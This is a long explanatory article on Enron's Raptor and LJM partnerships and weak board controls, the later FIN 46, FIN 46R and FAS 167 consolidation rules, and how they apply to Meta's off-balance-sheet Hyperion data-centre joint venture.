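The restructuring lasted about six months. As both share prices kept falling, the Raptors again owed hundreds of millions of dollars more than they could pay, and Enron terminated them on 28 September 2001. They had assets of about $2.5bn and liabilities of about $3.2bn. The shortfall, together with a $35m payment to LJM2, led to a charge of about $710m before tax, or the $544m after tax that Enron announced on 16 October.

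Correcting an accounting error accounted for $1bn of the $1.2bn cut in shareholders' equity, and terminating the Raptors accounted for the other $200m. Enron had given the Raptors shares and share contracts in exchange for promissory notes, and had added the notes to its equity. In August 2001, Andersen and Enron realised that the notes should have been deducted from equity, which would have left total equity unchanged.

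### Controls on paper

The board had set controls on Fastow's deals. Causey and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, were supposed to review and approve every deal with LJM2, and the board's audit committee was to review them all once a year. Fastow told directors in October 2000 that Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, also approved every deal.

Each of these checks was narrower than the directors believed. Causey said his main job was to see that the right people in the business unit had signed. Buy said he mainly looked at the risk to Enron. Neither had a procedure for finding every LJM deal, and some of the buy-backs apparently never reached them.

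Enron used an approval sheet for LJM deals, with the boxes for compliance already ticked. One question was whether any third party had advised Enron that the deal was unfair, and the answer would be "no" if Enron had not consulted one. Glisan, Causey and Buy signed the sheet for Raptor I between 22 May and 12 June 2000, over a month after the deal's official date. Skilling's signature is missing from that sheet and many others. He told investigators that he would sign if Causey and Buy had done so.

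Enron also told the board that its negotiators on LJM deals did not report to Fastow, but in at least 13 deals with LJM2 they did. Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, said he complained to Skilling in March 2000 that he had to negotiate against his own boss. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron, and Glisan replaced him.

The annual reviews by board committees reportedly took 10 to 15 minutes. Causey gave the directors a list of each year's deals, but the 1999 list left out two of the ten, and the 2000 list left out the buy-backs. He said he did not know the lists were incomplete. The directors could have questioned every deal listed and still not learned of the others. A safety log has the same weakness when the developer decides what to enter.

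The finance committee agreed in October 2000 that another board committee should review Fastow's pay from LJM. Apparently nobody reviewed it until newspapers began writing about the partnerships a year later. Enron then learned that he had received more than $30m.

### Disclosures that explained little

Enron disclosed the LJM partnerships, though newspapers often called them secret. Its 2000 and 2001 proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote, named Fastow as the manager and gave the number and approximate value of the deals. Footnotes to its accounts described the Raptors and how much revenue they had produced.

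An outside reader would still have struggled to work out what Enron was doing. From mid-2000 the footnotes called the partnerships "the Related Party". Enron disclosed paying $123m for options on its own shares, but not that they were put options, which pay off when the price falls. It reported buying $76m of investments from LJM2 without mentioning that it had sold them to LJM2 the year before. It told shareholders that the terms of the deals were comparable to those available from unrelated parties. Powers and colleagues could find no work to support this, and someone had written "need positive evidence" on a draft. Even with access to Enron's files, they could not match some of the disclosures to actual deals.

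Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Fastow did not want Enron to publish his LJM pay, and Enron's lawyers looked for a technical reason to leave it out. In a memo, Jordan Mintz, a lawyer in Fastow's group, passed on advice that people preparing the deals should be "as innocuous as possible" in their descriptions. The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee quoted the memo at a hearing recorded in the committee's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002).

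### The directors' defence and the Senate's findings

Staff from a Senate subcommittee interviewed 13 current and former Enron directors in April 2002. The directors seemed to be saying that the company's collapse had surprised them as much as anyone. Some had told Powers and colleagues that they approved LJM2 because they thought it would widen the choice of buyers for Enron's assets. They also expected Andersen to review the deals, and assumed that each business unit would hold out for the best price because its own results depended on it.

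In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations rejected most of this defence. It found that the board had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting and had failed to protect shareholders from unfair dealing by LJM. It listed more than a dozen warning signs over three years. In February 1999, for example, the audit committee heard that some of Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. In October 2000 the finance committee saw a presentation showing that almost half of Enron's assets were in unconsolidated affiliates. The subcommittee also found that financial ties to Enron had compromised some directors' independence.

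The directors' case is strongest on the later events. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had told board members, except possibly Skilling, about Raptor III or the March 2001 restructuring. In May 2000 Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18%, but in October he showed the partnership's investors a projection of 51%. Andersen partners met on 5 February 2001 to discuss serious concerns about LJM. A week later, two of them attended an audit committee meeting where Andersen reported no material weaknesses, and nobody interviewed remembered them raising those concerns.

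The board's approval of Raptor I is much harder to excuse. The directors knew that Enron's own shares would fund the hedge, and the list of risks they saw began with "accounting scrutiny". They had some reason to think the deal was proper, because according to the same list Andersen had reviewed it. But Andersen had helped to design the Raptors and billed about $1.3m for its work on them, so it was not an independent reviewer.

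Powers and Troubh wrote the assessment of the board without their colleague Winokur, because he had chaired its finance committee. They blamed the directors for asking too little about what they had been told, but not for failing to act on information that others withheld. The Senate subcommittee also accepted that some directors had been misinformed or misled at times.

### Records outside Enron's reach

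Enron had a chance to investigate the Raptors before it terminated them. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay gave the investigation to Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, even though the firm had prepared the legal papers for the Raptors. Enron and Vinson & Elkins agreed that the firm would not question Andersen's accounting or examine individual LJM deals in detail. On 15 October, the day before Enron announced the $544m charge, the firm reported that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation.

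The Powers committee examined the accounting but could see only Enron's side of the deals. The LJM partnerships refused to hand over documents, and their limited partners cited confidentiality agreements. The committee could not compel any of them to cooperate. It never established how LJM1 got the $64m to repay its note to Enron early, what happened to the Enron shares that LJM1 kept, or how much LJM2 paid for the work of Enron's staff.

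Congress could issue subpoenas, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gathered over a million pages of documents, but Congress could not make every witness answer questions. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Fastow and Michael Kopper, who had run Chewco and helped run LJM2, had each supplied some documents but refused to be interviewed. Both planned to invoke their right not to incriminate themselves at the February 2002 hearing. Causey and Buy planned to do the same, although committee staff had already interviewed them.

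Some people at Enron thought that asking Fastow about his LJM pay might compromise the partnerships' independence. Powers and colleagues disagreed, because that independence was supposed to come from the limited partners' rights, not from Fastow. While Fastow still wanted Enron's business, the company could have made access to the partnerships' books a condition of each deal. By late 2001, its investigators could only request access. A safety auditor would be in the same position if an AI developer's contract with a partner gave no right to see the partner's records.

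## FIN 46, FIN 46R and FAS 167: how the consolidation test was rewritten

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, replaced the 3% test with FASB Interpretation No. 46, or FIN 46, on 17 January 2003. Ellis (2003), in *FASB Interpretation No. 46*, describes FIN 46 as the culmination of a project that began after Enron's disclosures about its SPEs.

Under FIN 46, whoever held most of the votes in an ordinary subsidiary still consolidated it. The new rules covered entities that nobody controlled by voting. In projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*, Henry Phillips, who led a technical team at the accounting firm Deloitte, called them "an alternative consolidation model". An independent owner with 3% of the capital was no longer enough to keep an entity off a company's balance sheet. The companies involved had to work out which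 of them stood to lose or gain the most.

FASB said it was not trying to restrict the use of such entities. It argued that a company's accounts do not faithfully show what it owes if they leave out debts for which it is effectively responsible.

### Why FASB revised FIN 46 within a year

FIN 46 required companies to assess whether any one party had most of an entity's expected gains or losses. GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* called this "a seemingly simple economic test" that had proven difficult to implement. A firm that managed a pool of loans and bonds for investors had to count its management fees as part of its share of the gains. Such a manager might therefore have to consolidate the whole pool while owning little or none of the equity, as Marty Rosenblatt of Deloitte & Touche pointed out in Asset Securitization Report's *Market weighs impact of FIN 46*.

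FASB responded with a series of staff guidance notes and delayed the deadline for some uses of the rule. Law Journal Newsletters' *A New Reality for Lessors in Synthetic Leasing Transactions* (2004) reported that FASB was still discussing changes almost a year after issuing FIN 46. In December 2003, FASB adopted a revised version, FIN 46R, by five votes to two. Asset Securitization Report's *Down the chimney comes FIN 46* cited sources who said the SEC had put significant pressure on FASB to finish by year-end.

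The two dissenters, George Batavick and Leslie Seidman, objected that companies were calculating expected losses in different ways, so two entities with the same contracts could end up in different companies' accounts. The dissenters wanted clearer guidance and more time. Public companies had to apply the rules to their SPEs in accounts for periods ending after 15 December, and that date had already passed or was about to.

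John Foster, the only member to vote against the original FIN 46, had a more basic objection. Consolidation rules around the world rested on control, and he warned that FIN 46 would sometimes require a party without control to consolidate. In his example, two vehicles had identical terms and the same company making their decisions. One firm had supplied most of the first vehicle's assets and kept the riskiest part of the income from them, so it would probably have to consolidate that vehicle, even with no say in running it. Several firms had supplied the second vehicle's assets, none more than half, so their retained interests would not count and the company making the decisions might have to consolidate instead.

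### Deciding whether an entity is a VIE

The main text of FIN 46R is available in an unlikely place, a 2010 legal brief to which the US Department of Labor attached it. The first step is to decide whether an entity is a variable interest entity (VIE), meaning one whose equity is too small, or whose owners' rights are too weak, for share ownership to show who controls it. Any one of these conditions is enough:

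- The equity at risk is too small for the entity to finance its activities without further support from parties who would share its losses.
- The equity holders, as a group, lack the power to make the important decisions, the obligation to absorb losses or the right to receive the profits.
- Some investors' votes are out of proportion to their financial stakes, and nearly all of the entity's activity is for an investor with too few votes.

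FASB included the last condition to stop a sponsor from avoiding consolidation by giving out votes that meant little in practice.

For the first condition, FIN 46R presumed that equity below 10% of total assets was too small. A company could rebut this by showing that the entity had already financed itself without extra support, that similar entities managed on the same amount, or that the equity exceeded the entity's expected losses. Even 10% was not automatically enough, because a risky entity might need more. Thomas Ratcliffe warned accountants in the *Journal of Accountancy* that the figure was "not a safe harbor". FASB was trying to avoid giving deal-makers another number to aim for, as the 3% test had done.

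FIN 46R also narrowed what counted as equity at risk. It excluded money that the entity, or another party involved with it, had given or lent to the investor. It also did not treat investors as bearing the entity's losses if someone involved was protecting them. Chewco's supposed outside equity would have failed this second provision because of its cash collateral.

Some entities were exempt. A company generally did not have to assess an operating business unless the company had helped to design the business, provided most of its financial support or was the main user of its services, or unless the business mainly carried out asset-backed financing. A larger exemption covered "qualifying" SPEs, which passively held financial assets such as mortgages. The company that had sold the assets to such an SPE did not have to consolidate it, and in most cases neither did anyone else.

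### Finding the variable interests

Each company involved with a VIE then had to identify its variable interests, meaning stakes whose value changes with the value of the VIE's net assets. Shares are the obvious example, but the SEC staff's 2005 report also lists debt, guarantees, service contracts, put options and total return swaps. A lender loses money if the assets cannot cover its loan, and a guarantor then has to pay. A company that has sold the VIE a put option loses money if the assets fall far enough. A manager shares in the gains if its fee rises with profits.

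This was a large change from the 3% test, which had allowed guarantees such as Enron's for Chewco's bank loan. The SEC staff give the example of a company that owns half of an entity's voting shares and is the only guarantor of its debt. Before FIN 46R, the company might not have had to consolidate the entity. Under FIN 46R, the guarantee would probably require it to do so if the entity is a VIE.

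A company also had to count interests held by its related parties and by its "de facto agents" as its own. The agents included:

- the company's officers, employees and directors
- anyone who had received their stake from the company as a contribution or a loan
- anyone who could not finance their own operations without the company's support
- anyone who needed the company's approval to sell or pledge their stake, if this limited their ability to manage its risks or profit from it
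- anyone with a close business relationship to the company, such as a professional firm and a major client.

FIN 46R counted any employee's variable interest as the employer's, so it would not have mattered that Michael Kopper, who ran Chewco, was not a senior officer of Enron. If the members of a related group together held enough to require consolidation, the member "most closely associated" with the VIE had to consolidate it. Companies had to judge which member that was from the VIE's design, its importance to each member, each member's exposure to losses and whether one member was acting for another.

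### Choosing the primary beneficiary

A VIE's primary beneficiary must consolidate it. Under FIN 46R, this was the party that would absorb more than half of the VIE's expected losses or receive more than half of its expected residual returns. If one party had most of the losses and another most of the returns, the one with the losses consolidated. If no party had a majority of either, nobody consolidated. The SEC staff explain that the test used exposure because a party with most of it was likely to be in control.

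"Expected losses" does not have its everyday meaning here. A company estimated the VIE's possible values and their probabilities, and worked out the average. Expected losses are the shortfalls below that average, weighted by probability:

expected losses = sum of (probability × shortfall below the average)

Expected residual returns are the gains above the average, calculated in the same way. A VIE that is certain to make a profit can still have expected losses, because its profit might fall below that average.

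A company made these decisions when it first became involved with an entity. It had to reassess whether the entity was a VIE after certain events, such as a contract change that affected the equity at risk, or a move into activities that raised expected losses. Returning money to equity investors could also require a new assessment if it left other parties exposed to losses. Talon's $41m payment to LJM2 was this kind of transaction. Ordinary losses did not require a new assessment.

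The rules for reconsidering the primary beneficiary were narrower. They applied when parties bought or sold variable interests, when the VIE issued new ones, or when a change in contracts moved losses or returns from the primary beneficiary to someone unrelated. A company that only gained more influence over a VIE did not have to reconsider.

A company with a significant variable interest in a VIE, but which was not its primary beneficiary, still had to disclose the VIE's purpose, size and activities, its own involvement and when that began, and the most it could lose. FIN 46R let a company leave out an entity created before the end of 2003 if it could not get the information it needed despite an "exhaustive effort", but the company had to disclose how many entities it had left out and why. A developer's safety log could include a similar list of outside work that the developer knows about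 but has not logged.

Early disclosures about unconsolidated entities were patchy. A separate SEC rule required companies to discuss off-balance-sheet arrangements in a dedicated section of the annual report. Only 7.5% of the 200 companies the SEC staff examined discussed variable interests in unconsolidated VIEs in that section. The staff thought companies had probably not identified everything they should have.

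### An illustration with a $6m note

Suppose a sponsor sets up an entity, chooses its assets and makes all its decisions. The entity will be worth either $110m or $90m, with equal probability. Its average value is $100m, so its expected losses are 0.5 × $10m = $5m, and its expected residual returns are also $5m.

An outside investor buys a note that takes the first $6m of any loss. The sponsor covers any further loss and keeps all the gains. The illustration ignores interest on the note.

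| | Outside investor | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the entity is worth $90m | $6m | $4m |
| Share of expected losses | 0.5 × $6m = $3m (60%) | 0.5 × $4m = $2m (40%) |
| Share of expected residual returns | None | $5m (100%) |
| Makes the decisions | No | Yes |

If the entity is a VIE, FIN 46R requires the outside investor to consolidate it, because the party that bears most of the losses must consolidate even if another party receives most of the returns. The sponsor leaves the entity off its balance sheet, although the sponsor runs it and keeps all the gains.

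The result also depends heavily on the size of the note. If the note took only the first $4m of losses, the investor's share would be $2m, or 40%, and the sponsor would have to consolidate. Cutting the note by $2m would move an entity worth about $100m from one company's accounts to another's without changing who runs it.

The calculation depends on an accurate forecast. If the entity's value unexpectedly fell to $60m, the outside investor would lose $6m and the sponsor $34m, or 85% of the total loss.

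### How banks used expected loss notes

Banks used this approach to keep commercial-paper conduits off their balance sheets. A conduit buys assets such as unpaid customer invoices from companies, with money raised by selling short-term debt called commercial paper. The sponsoring bank earns fees, promises cash if the conduit cannot sell new paper, and covers some of the losses. CFO put the market at $734bn in 2003. Conduit assets came to about $20bn at JP Morgan Chase, $39.5bn at Bank One and $55bn at Citigroup.

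At first it looked as though banks would have to consolidate their conduits. CFO calculated that they would then need capital equal to 8% of the assets, or $4.4bn for Citigroup's $55bn. Most banks instead sold an outsider an "expected loss note", a security designed to absorb most of the conduit's expected losses before the bank's own support was needed. The outsider became the primary beneficiary and put the conduit's assets and debts in its own accounts.

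First, someone had to estimate the expected losses. Mellon Financial had a conduit with $1.2bn of assets that had not come close to a loss in 12 years. Jonathan Widich, who managed it, said an estimate of zero "wasn't going to cut it with the accountants". His team took data on how often credit-rating agencies downgraded similar assets, and assumed that every downgraded asset would default. They added historical figures for losses on corporate defaults and simulated thousands of combinations. Mellon's auditors accepted an estimate below 0.1% of the assets, or less than $1.2m.

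CFO also estimated the cost of a hypothetical note. If expected losses were 0.2% of assets and the investor wanted a 25% return, the extra cost would be 0.05% of assets, or $50,000 on a $100m transaction. A note of slightly more than $200,000 would cover all the expected losses. Under the 3% test, an outside owner would have needed $3m at risk in an entity that size. For very safe assets, the new rule could therefore let a sponsor avoid consolidation with much less outside money than the old rule required.

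By autumn 2003, HSBC, Citigroup, Mellon, Fleet and Royal Bank of Canada had restructured at least some of their conduits in this way. The notes were by far the most popular method, but banks tried others. Bank of America reportedly got the companies that had sold assets to some of its conduits to consolidate their own portions. A few banks discussed combining their conduits so that no single bank would have a majority.

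The banks' auditors examined the estimates, and bankers discussed the method with the financial press, so the deals were not hidden. The assets appeared in somebody's accounts, but often not in those a bank's shareholders would read. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reported that structurers wanted hedge funds, which seldom publish accounts, to buy the notes and consolidate the deals.

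Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, studied how conduit sponsors responded to FIN 46 and a similar Canadian rule. They found that the volume of asset-backed commercial paper began to fall when FASB first proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it, and that those banks also undertook costly restructurings to avoid consolidation. Weak demand for credit could also have reduced the volume, but the timing of the decline and its concentration among banks subject to the new rules make accounting a likely cause.

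The notes did not protect banks from a crisis. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2010) examines the conduits that ran into trouble in 2007 and finds that banks had guaranteed the conduits' assets in ways that reduced the banks' capital requirements but let outside investors fall back on the banks for payment. Banks with more exposure to conduits had lower stock returns at the start of the crisis. The paper studies guarantees, not the effect of the notes, but its findings fit the illustration above, in which an outsider can hold most of the losses in a forecast while the sponsor bears most of a severe loss.

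### What FIN 46R brought onto balance sheets

The Federal Reserve first reported that US commercial banks had added $28bn of loans and securities by consolidating VIEs, and later raised the figure to about $71bn (*Revised Supplementary Information Regarding Balance Sheet Data for December 17, 2003*). Even the higher figure is well below the $114.5bn held in the conduits of JP Morgan Chase, Bank One and Citigroup alone.

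The SEC staff sampled the 100 largest US-listed companies and 100 others chosen at random. Together, these companies had consolidated VIEs with about $208bn of assets and $170bn of liabilities, or roughly 2% of their totals. The staff estimated that all 10,100 active companies together had consolidated VIEs with about $516bn of assets. In most cases, however, companies did not state in their filings whether they had consolidated a VIE because of FIN 46R, so these amounts do not measure the rule's effect.

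Fewer than 4% of the companies said the effect was material or that they expected it to be. The staff noticed that FIN 46R had brought in many joint ventures and jointly owned companies, but could not tell whether it had greatly increased the number of consolidated SPEs. Seven of the 100 largest companies mentioned restructuring arrangements around the time the rule took effect.

The staff accepted that in some restructurings the sponsor had really given up risk or control, so not consolidating the entity was correct. Other changes seemed to have less substance, and structures designed to work around FIN 46R had already appeared. The staff recommended that FASB consider basing all consolidation decisions on effective control.

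Some of the entities that companies did consolidate were ordinary. Ratcliffe reports that Coors, a brewer, added three joint ventures, and the furniture company La-Z-Boy added several independent dealers that ran its stores. The computer maker Dell owned 70% of Dell Financial Services, a joint venture that arranged loans and leases for its customers, but did not control it. Although Dell's partner, CIT, bore all the venture's losses, Dell concluded that it was the primary beneficiary, possibly because it received 70% of the profits and so would bear most of any shortfall from expected profits. Consolidating the venture added $55m to Dell's assets and liabilities and did not change its net income.

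Consolidation can also affect legal rights. In the brief that reproduces FIN 46R, the Department of Labor argued that US whistleblower protections for employees of public companies also cover employees of their consolidated subsidiaries. It gave the example of Berkshire Hathaway, where only about 20 of roughly 233,000 employees worked directly for the parent at its headquarters. Under a narrower reading, most of the others would probably have had no protection if they reported fraud.

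### FAS 167: power and significant exposure

On 12 June 2009, after the financial crisis, FASB replaced the majority test with Statement No. 167, or FAS 167. The standard is now part of Topic 810 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 810), FASB's single collection of US accounting rules. FASB's *Improvements to Financial Reporting by Enterprises Involved with Variable Interest Entities* (2009) sets out the two things that now make a company the primary beneficiary:

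1. It has the power to direct the activities that most significantly affect the VIE's economic performance.
2. It has an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the VIE.

A company can now have to consolidate an entity without bearing most of its losses or receiving most of its returns. In the illustration, the sponsor directs the entity, covers losses above $6m and keeps all the gains, so it has to consolidate. The outside investor could lose a significant amount but has no power over the entity, so it does not. If the note were large enough to cover the entire $10m loss, the sponsor would still have to consolidate because it would still receive the gains. To avoid consolidation, it would have to give up its power or nearly all of its exposure.

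Other changes made the test harder to work around. Companies must disregard any term or transaction that has no substantive effect on who has power or exposure. Under the 2009 text, equity holders' rights to remove a decision-maker counted in deciding whether an entity was a VIE only if one holder, together with its related parties, could use them alone. LJM2's limited partners needed a large majority to remove Andrew Fastow, so their right would not have counted.

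FASB also ended the exemption for qualifying SPEs and required companies to keep reassessing whether they are a VIE's primary beneficiary. The proposals behind FAS 167 had called for this continual reassessment, according to IAS Plus, Deloitte's accounting news site. Under the final standard, gaining power over a VIE can lead to consolidation even if nobody has bought or sold a stake.

For conduits, the change removed the basis of the expected loss note. According to a June analysis carried by Mondaq (2009), many sponsors had avoided consolidation because the majority test made the note holders the primary beneficiaries. The new test appeared to require more sponsors to consolidate. FASB had largely accepted Foster's point that consolidation should follow control, although it kept exposure as a second condition. Without that condition, a hired manager with no real stake might have to consolidate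 a client's entity.

### What still depends on judgement

Removing the majority calculation left companies with harder judgements to make. They first have to decide which activities matter most to a VIE's performance. Suppose a VIE owns a power station that one company built, another runs from day to day, and a third can decide to sell. Whose power matters most depends on whether building costs, operations or the sale price will affect the VIE's results the most. If the most important decisions require the agreement of several unrelated parties, none of them may have power alone, and then none of them consolidates the VIE.

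FASB set no percentage for "potentially significant". That avoids creating another target like 3%, but two careful accountants may disagree about what qualifies. Companies also have to judge whether a term is substantive, and whether a decision-maker's fee is ordinary pay for a service or a real stake in the results. The Mondaq analysis noted that each company makes its own decision, so two companies could both conclude that they should consolidate the same VIE. It is also possible that neither would consolidate it, because each wrongly assumes that the other should.

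Later updates have not settled these questions. FASB (2015) restated the two-part test and explained that a primary beneficiary does not have to be a shareholder and could be a lender or guarantor. In May 2025, FASB changed how companies identify the acquirer in some purchases of VIEs, which is a narrower matter than who should consolidate one.

Companies in many other countries follow standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which studied the US approach before writing its own. IASB's *Consolidation (Including Special Purpose Entities)* (2006) contains a briefing on FIN 46R by Edward Trott, a FASB member who had voted for both versions. The IASB's current standard, IFRS 10 (2011), applies one test to every kind of entity. An investor must consolidate an entity if it has power over the entity, is exposed to variable returns from it, and can use its power to affect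 those returns. This test usually gives the same answer as FAS 167 for a VIE, but the two sets of rules differ more for ordinary companies. Under IFRS 10, an investor with 49% of the votes may have control if the other shares are widely scattered. In 2005 the SEC staff thought such an investor could almost certainly set policy, but US rules did not treat it as having control.

Under FAS 167, a company does not have to consolidate an entity if someone else directs the activities that matter most, even if the company pays for most of what the entity does and is its only customer. Meta had to judge who directs those activities at a joint venture that owns one of its AI data centres.

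## Meta's Hyperion data centre: the current test applied to AI computing

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to supply computing for AI. The campus belongs to a joint venture, a variable interest entity (VIE) that Meta does not consolidate. Meta publishes the main terms and its reasons for not consolidating the venture, so outsiders can follow most of the argument.

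### Who builds, pays for and uses the campus

Meta (2025) announced the venture on 21 October 2025. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. Each side agreed to pay its share of about $27bn in development costs. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7bn in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3bn. The $27bn covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but apparently not the computers inside.

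Much of the money comes from bonds. *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), an article in the capital-markets magazine IFR, reports that an SPE called Beignet Investor raised $27.3bn of debt for the project. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that lenders competed hard for the deal because Meta agreed to guarantee part of the campus's value.

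Meta manages the construction, provides property management and will lease every building. According to its quarterly report for January to March 2026, Meta (2026), the leases start in 2029 and run for four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The report puts Meta's commitment for the first four years at about $12.31bn. At an unchanged rent, 20 years would cost about $62bn.

The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) puts the maturity of the bonds funding the project at about 24 years, much longer than the four-year lease term. The guarantee covers most of that gap. During the first 16 years of operations, if Meta ends or does not renew a lease and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any amount by which the property's value falls below an agreed threshold. The thresholds add up to about $28bn at the start and fall over time. Suppose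 the total has fallen to $25bn when Meta leaves the whole campus. Meta would pay $7bn if the campus were then worth $18bn, and nothing if it were worth $26bn.

Bondholders can therefore expect either more rent or, if the campus has lost value, a payment from Meta, so they are relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, lists Hyperion among deals in which the bond "tracks the tenant's own credit".

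### Does Meta direct what matters most?

FAS 167 requires Meta to consolidate the venture if it has both power over it and significant exposure to it.

The exposure is hard to dispute. Meta put the most it could lose at $45.99bn on 31 March 2026, which is well above the cost of building the campus because it includes rent as well as the guarantee:

- about $28bn under the guarantee
- $12.31bn in rent for the first four years
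- $2.37bn for the stake it already holds
- roughly $3.3bn, the remainder, in money it still expects to put in

The difficult part of the test is deciding who has power over the venture. The venture's activities include building the campus, running it, deciding how long Meta stays and finding new tenants or buyers if Meta leaves. Meta concluded that this last activity, which it calls "remarketing", affects the venture's results the most. It says it is not the primary beneficiary because it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most. The filing does not say who has that power, but Blue Owl's funds are the obvious candidate because they own 80% of the venture.

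There is a reasonable case for this. The first leases bring in less than half of what the campus costs, so the owners' return depends on what happens after 2033. If Meta leaves, a good sale or a new tenant could be worth billions of dollars. Meta may also be managing construction as a service, following a plan and budget agreed with its partner. A tenant that is free to leave does not normally control its landlord.

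But nobody needs to remarket the campus unless Meta decides to leave. Until then, Meta is the venture's only tenant and also manages the site. International Business Times' *Analysts Hear Echoes Of Enron In AI Data Center Financing* (2026) says the arrangement also lets Meta make construction decisions. The guarantee further weakens Meta's argument, because Meta covers much of the loss if remarketing goes badly. The outside investors therefore have less to lose than their 80% stake suggests.

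Whether Meta is the primary beneficiary depends almost entirely on which activity is judged most important. If it were construction or day-to-day operation, and Meta's contracts give it real discretion over that work, Meta would look much more like the primary beneficiary.

### What the auditor and the critics said

EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the treatment and gave the 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion. It also listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for judgements that were especially hard to audit. IFR's opinion column *Hyperion irony* (2026) quotes EY as saying that checking Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging" because it took judgement to decide which activities mattered most and who directed them. The column traces such warnings to the reforms that followed the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

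A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, said auditors rarely label one specific, high-profile deal at a major client a critical audit matter. The label does not mean that the auditor disagrees with the company.

Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal went further, writing that the outcome "looks too good to be true, and it probably is" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'*). The IFR columnist asked how Meta could keep something off its balance sheet while being so clearly exposed to it. Exposure alone does not settle the question, and the columnist allowed that Meta might be right under the rules, but warned that another auditor could reach a different answer on a similar deal. Meta may soon have such a deal to assess, because in March 2026 it approved a plan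 to contribute another $1.48bn of data-centre assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to a third party for joint development.

### Why the rent and the guarantee are not on the balance sheet either

Separate rules on leases keep most of Meta's commitments to the venture off the company's balance sheet, and they would apply even if Meta owned none of the venture.

The credit-rating agency Moody's explains how this works in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). A lease creates no liability on the balance sheet until it begins, which for Hyperion means 2029. Rent for a renewal period counts only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. A payment under this type of guarantee counts only if it is "probable".

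Companies can follow these rules honestly and still record neither the rent they would owe on renewing a lease nor a payment they might owe under a guarantee. The main components in a data centre last about four to six years, so renewing a lease also means deciding whether to buy a new generation of equipment. Meta can fairly say that it does not know what it will do in 2033. But it will owe more rent if it renews, and it will owe money under the guarantee if it leaves when the campus is worth too little. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told IFR that the accounting "is not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's said it might add to its own measure of a company's debt in such cases.

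S&P, a rival agency that Beignet Investor hired to assess the deal, was less concerned. It said that the site's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to count the debt as Meta's, but that Meta had enough freedom to leave. It disregarded the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold.

That appraisal is only moderately reassuring, because Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI computing has fallen, which is also when the campus would be hardest to let or sell. The Raptors, too, were weakest when Enron needed them most. Meta has far more resources than the Raptors had, and Hyperion's value does not depend on Meta's share price, but Meta could still have to pay out on its guarantee in a bad year for its AI business.

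### Enron comparisons and the $1.65tn estimate

By July 2026 journalists were comparing this kind of financing with Enron's. Iacone (2026), in *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also used VIEs to help pay for data centres and energy projects. Tom Selling, an accounting consultant, asked her, without accusing any company, what would happen if one of them was "a house of cards" using the accounting treatment to prop itself up. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies speculative bubbles, told Law360 that he feared even the largest companies might run short of money and turn to "creative accounting".

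The same month, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei estimated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet debt, about eight times as much as four years earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, compares this with the companies' $1.35tn in reported debt and describes the money as tied up in vehicles like Enron's.

That description is probably wrong for most of the total. Meta's filing puts its maximum exposure to all its unconsolidated VIEs, including Hyperion, at about $52bn. The filing also lists $182.9bn for leases that have not begun and $237.7bn for contracts Meta cannot cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, data centres and other equipment. These two commitments total about $421bn, the same figure that International Business Times gives as Meta's off-balance-sheet debt. That article draws on a separate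 count, which includes purchases of chips and energy and comes to more than $1.8tn across large technology companies.

Nikkei's total probably consists largely of the same kinds of commitment. Moody's found that the same five companies had $662bn of leases that had not begun at the end of 2025, which would account for a large part of it. Future rent and server orders are obligations to pay for things the company has not yet received, whereas Enron's entities had already borrowed the money. A company that overcommitted could still get into serious trouble. The $421bn appears to leave out the $28bn guarantee, which is the feature of Hyperion that most resembles Enron's arrangements.

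### The case that Hyperion is not another Enron

Gil Luria, an analyst whom Stanciuc quotes, said that Enron's crime "wasn't having special purpose vehicles" but hiding them. The two cases differ greatly in this respect. Enron told shareholders about "the Related Party" in terms that few could follow. Meta announced its venture in a press release, and its filings disclose the ownership split, the rent, the guarantee, the most it could lose and its reason for not consolidating. An auditor examined that reason and drew investors' attention to it. No evidence has emerged that Meta concealed a side agreement like the one that disqualified Chewco from off-balance-sheet treatment.

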